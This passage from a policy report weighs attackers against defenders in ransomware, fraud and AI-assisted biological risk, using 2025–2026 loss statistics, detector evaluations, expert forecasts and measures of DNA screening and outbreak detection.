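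The disagreement over whether to publish a weakness depends partly on how long it takes to replace the broken method and how soon attackers would find the weakness themselves. Suppose replacement takes five years and attackers will find the weakness in two. If the finders keep it secret while the replacement goes ahead, attackers have three years to use it. If they publish at once, attackers have all five. But if secrecy means that nobody starts replacing the method until the attacks begin, attackers also have five years, starting later. So secrecy helps only if the people who must replace the method know enough to begin. Nobody outside the companies and the government can check whether those people know enough.

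### Ransomware victims and ransom payments

Many ransomware gangs pressure victims by listing them on public websites, and several companies count the listings. Check Point counted 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026). For the same quarter, GuidePoint counted 2,760 and Comparitech counted 2,627, according to *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026). All three totals were records, and GuidePoint's was 75% higher than a year earlier.

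Gangs often remove victims who pay, so these lists get longer when more victims refuse, which biases any judgement about defence. Among GuidePoint's own clients, the share who paid fell from 50% to 21% in a year. If payment rates had fallen this much everywhere and gangs listed everyone who refused, the share of victims on the lists would have risen from 50% to 79%. That would make the lists 58% longer even with no increase in attacks, so the number of attacks would have risen by only about 11% instead of 75%.

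This is an extreme case, since GuidePoint's figure comes from 29 clients with unusually serious attacks, and payment rates elsewhere were already low. Gangs also invent victims and republish old cases. An insurer's caseload is a better check because it doesn't depend on what gangs publish. Cases at Beazley's security company rose by about 38% in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Beazley Finds Ransomware Cases Rose 38% as Exposed Services Were Targeted* (2026). So the number of attacks probably grew, though it's hard to say by how much.

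Total ransomware payments barely changed between 2024 and 2025. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, found $820 million in ransoms for 2025 and expects the total to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The drop in the headline comes from comparing the first count for 2025 with the final total for 2024, $892 million. The first count for 2024 was $813 million, so between first counts, payments rose by about 1% before inflation and fell slightly after it. Only 28% of victims paid in 2025, a record low, probably in part because of better backups and faster recovery.

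Ransoms are a small part of the harm. One attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times the total that victims paid ransomware gangs that year. Many gangs now steal data and threaten to publish it, without locking any files. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of its clients' cases in the third quarter ended without a payment. Refusing to pay reduces gangs' income, but it doesn't protect the customers whose data the gangs already have.

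Judging by these figures, attackers are gaining in cyberspace. We can be fairly confident of this for speed and the repair backlog, where several companies with different data agree. We should have little confidence in it for total harm, because nobody adds up the cost of disruption and stolen data, and ransom payments suggest the opposite.

Experts mostly disagree about what happens next. David Chismon of the British centre expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Abbasi thinks no amount of extra staff can close the gap without automation. The centre's own advice gives more reason for hope, since it implies that an organisation that does the basics well can still stop nearly all attacks. That is harder for small organisations. Sophos (2026) found that those with 100 to 250 employees stopped 34% of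 ransomware attacks before encryption or extortion, while those with 3,001 to 5,000 stopped 46%.

### Fraud losses in three countries

The FBI's complaint centre recorded losses from internet crime, most of it fraud, of $12.5 billion in 2023, $16.6 billion in 2024 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. Losses rose about 67% in two years, or 58% after inflation. More internet use can't explain much of the rise, because nearly all American adults were already online. The number of complaints rose by only about 15%, so most of the increase came from larger losses per complaint.

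British figures are more useful for judging defence because banks also report how much fraud they prevent. The table uses UK Finance figures for "unauthorised" fraud, in which a criminal uses somebody's card or account without permission.

| | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen | £709 million | £722 million | £372 million |
| Prevented | £1,250 million | £1,450 million | £870 million |
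| Share prevented | 64% | 67% | 70% |

Criminals attempted about 11% more of this fraud by value in 2024 than in 2023, but losses rose by only 2%, less than inflation, so the defence seems to be keeping up. However, the prevented amounts are the banks' own estimates, and if a criminal tries the same stolen card at five shops, a bank may count five prevented frauds.

Banks have had less success stopping scams in which criminals persuade customers to send the money themselves. Losses from these scams rose again in early 2025, as the chapter on chronic harm described. Better card security may have caused some of that rise by pushing criminals to deceive customers instead.

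Australia's reported scam losses fell for a while, from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.03 billion in 2024, even though voice cloning and chatbots were spreading quickly. The government set up a National Anti-Scam Centre in 2023 to get banks, phone companies and police to share information, but other things also changed in those years, so the fall doesn't prove that the centre worked. It does show that fraud losses can shrink while criminals' tools improve.

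### How much of the fraud comes from AI

Complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million in losses in 2025, about 4% of the total. Even if AI-related losses had been zero in 2024, their growth would explain only about a fifth of the $4.3 billion increase in total losses between the two years.

The true share is probably higher, because many victims can't tell that a message or voice came from software, but nobody knows how much higher. Bengio and colleagues describe the misuse of AI for scams as well documented but found little systematic data on how common or severe it is. It is also unclear what counts as AI fraud, since a criminal who uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email might have stolen the same money without it.

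In 2024, the consulting firm Deloitte forecast that generative AI could help push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. This would require growth of about 34% a year. The FBI's totals for internet crime losses have stayed fairly close to that path so far, though 2025 was slightly below it. The forecast covers all fraud, although people sometimes quote it as a forecast of AI fraud. Its starting figure is close to the FBI's total for all internet crime. Losses could therefore reach $40 billion whether AI caused most of the rise or very little of it.

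### Detection tools and warnings

Deepfake detectors are much less accurate on fakes in circulation than on laboratory test sets. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) collected fakes that had circulated on social media and elsewhere in 2024 and tested leading open-source detectors on them. On a standard measure of accuracy, the detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than they had on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. A bank buying a detector should therefore ask for test results on recent fakes from its own customers' calls.

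Warnings seem to help if they are recent. Jeremy Burke and colleagues (2022) gave people short texts or videos about investment fraud and then offered them both genuine and fraudulent investments. The lesson reduced people's interest in the fraudulent ones for at least three months, and for six months with a reminder. This was an online experiment without real criminals, so the effect may be smaller when a fraudster has spent a month befriending the victim through daily phone calls.

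The FBI's warnings to victims of cryptocurrency fraud, described in the chapter on layers of defence, are closer to a field test. The FBI itself estimated the savings, and there was no comparison group, but warning a particular person about a particular payment plausibly works better than a poster. It also costs much more, since someone has to identify and call each victim.

Whether attackers or defenders are gaining depends on the country and the kind of fraud. Attackers are clearly gaining in the United States, though reported losses alone can't show whether the cause is more attempts or weaker defences. British banks are keeping pace with stolen-card fraud, but neither side is clearly ahead on scams. Claims that AI has shifted the balance anywhere deserve low confidence. AI researchers tend to expect a surge in AI fraud, while fraud-team managers can reply that most of their losses still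 come from familiar tricks. Neither group can prove the other wrong until investigators record AI's role in each case.

### Why a record without attacks says little

There is no public record of a biological attack with AI's help that killed large numbers of people. Biological attacks on that scale were extremely rare before AI as well, so the lack of a recorded case is weak evidence that defences are working.

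In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in a given year. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. At 0.3% a year, the chance of getting through four years without such an epidemic is

0.997⁴ = 98.8%

If the annual risk of an incident is 0.3%, the chance of four years without one is 98.8%. If the risk rises fivefold to 1.5%, that chance is still 94.1%. Four years without an incident should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

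The experts also underestimated how quickly AI itself would improve. Most didn't expect it to match the virologists until after 2030, but a test with the organisation SecureBio suggested a model had already done so in 2025.

Good results on a written test don't guarantee success in a laboratory. In mid-2025, the research group Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks using either AI or only the internet. Four people with AI completed the core tasks (about 5%), compared with five of those without it (about 7%). That is reassuring, but with so few completions the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The AI group also did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, and the models used are now well over a year out of date.

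Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, note that government AI institutes also treat such an attack as a credible concern. They make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack might happen, a useful precaution against fitting an explanation to the event afterwards.

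### Measuring biological defences without an attack

An assessor can measure the defences directly, since each has something to count even in a quiet year.

Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues got AI-redesigned toxin genes past some screening software, then worked with its makers to fix it before publishing in *Science* in 2025. Afterwards the tools caught, on average, about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The share of companies that screen matters as much as the software's accuracy. Members of the industry's main screening group hold an estimated 80% of the world's capacity, so if only they screened, and each caught 97%, they would refuse about 78% of dangerous orders. Perfect software would raise that to 80%, while getting every company to screen would raise it to 97%.

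Researchers can measure detection time in ordinary outbreaks. A common target, 7-1-7, is for a country to detect an outbreak within seven days, report it within one more day and complete the first response within another seven. Aaron Bochner and colleagues (2023) examined 41 outbreaks in five countries and found that 54% met the detection target and 27% met all three. If cases double every four days, a country that detects an outbreak two weeks late faces about 11 times as many cases.

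An assessor should count how many recommendations from preparedness exercises have been carried out, as well as how many exercises have been held. In 2016 the British government rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that its preparations were inadequate. By June 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, it had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

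A useful measure of a stockpile is the amount held as a share of the amount needed. In March 2020, American officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks the country would need in a year of severe pandemic, even though it contained tens of millions of them.

None of these measures shows a clear trend for 2026, so this report rates the balance between attack and defence on biological threats as undecided, with low confidence. The repair to screening software favours defenders, but AI models can now supply more knowledge about laboratory work, which favours attackers. Experts disagree about how much that knowledge helps someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

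### Comparing the three domains

Software repairs are the cheapest defence to copy. Once someone has repaired a library, each further copy costs almost nothing, which gives cyber defence its best long-term prospects. Installing the repairs is expensive, and a government could probably do the most good there, for example by requiring devices to update themselves safely. DNA screening software is also cheap to copy, but each vaccine dose and mask has to be made and delivered separately.

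A bank can introduce a new fraud check for all its customers overnight, but each customer has to learn separately to call back on a known number. People are also becoming the weak point in cyberattacks. Attackers got in through voice calls in 11% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, while the share for email phishing had dropped to 6%. Coveware warns that gangs are now phoning senior partners at law firms, whose numbers are on their firms' websites. As software gets harder to break into, more attackers will presumably turn to deceiving people, and the resulting losses will offset some of the progress in cybersecurity.

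The three domains differ most in how much harm one failure can cause. A bank that misses a scam can refund the victim and change its rules the next day. A cyberattack on a shared supplier can stop thousands of organisations at once, but most of them recover. A pandemic could kill more people in a year than fraud and cyberattacks have seriously harmed in decades, so a good average result is not very reassuring.

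The experts in the 2025 forecast thought that mandatory DNA screening, together with stronger safeguards on AI models, could bring the yearly risk back down from 1.5% to 0.4%. If such an epidemic killed 100,000 people, that reduction would save an average of 1,100 lives a year. But even at a yearly risk of 1.5%, there is an 86% chance that a decade passes without such an epidemic, so a government that paid for the safeguards probably couldn't tell from its statistics whether they had worked.
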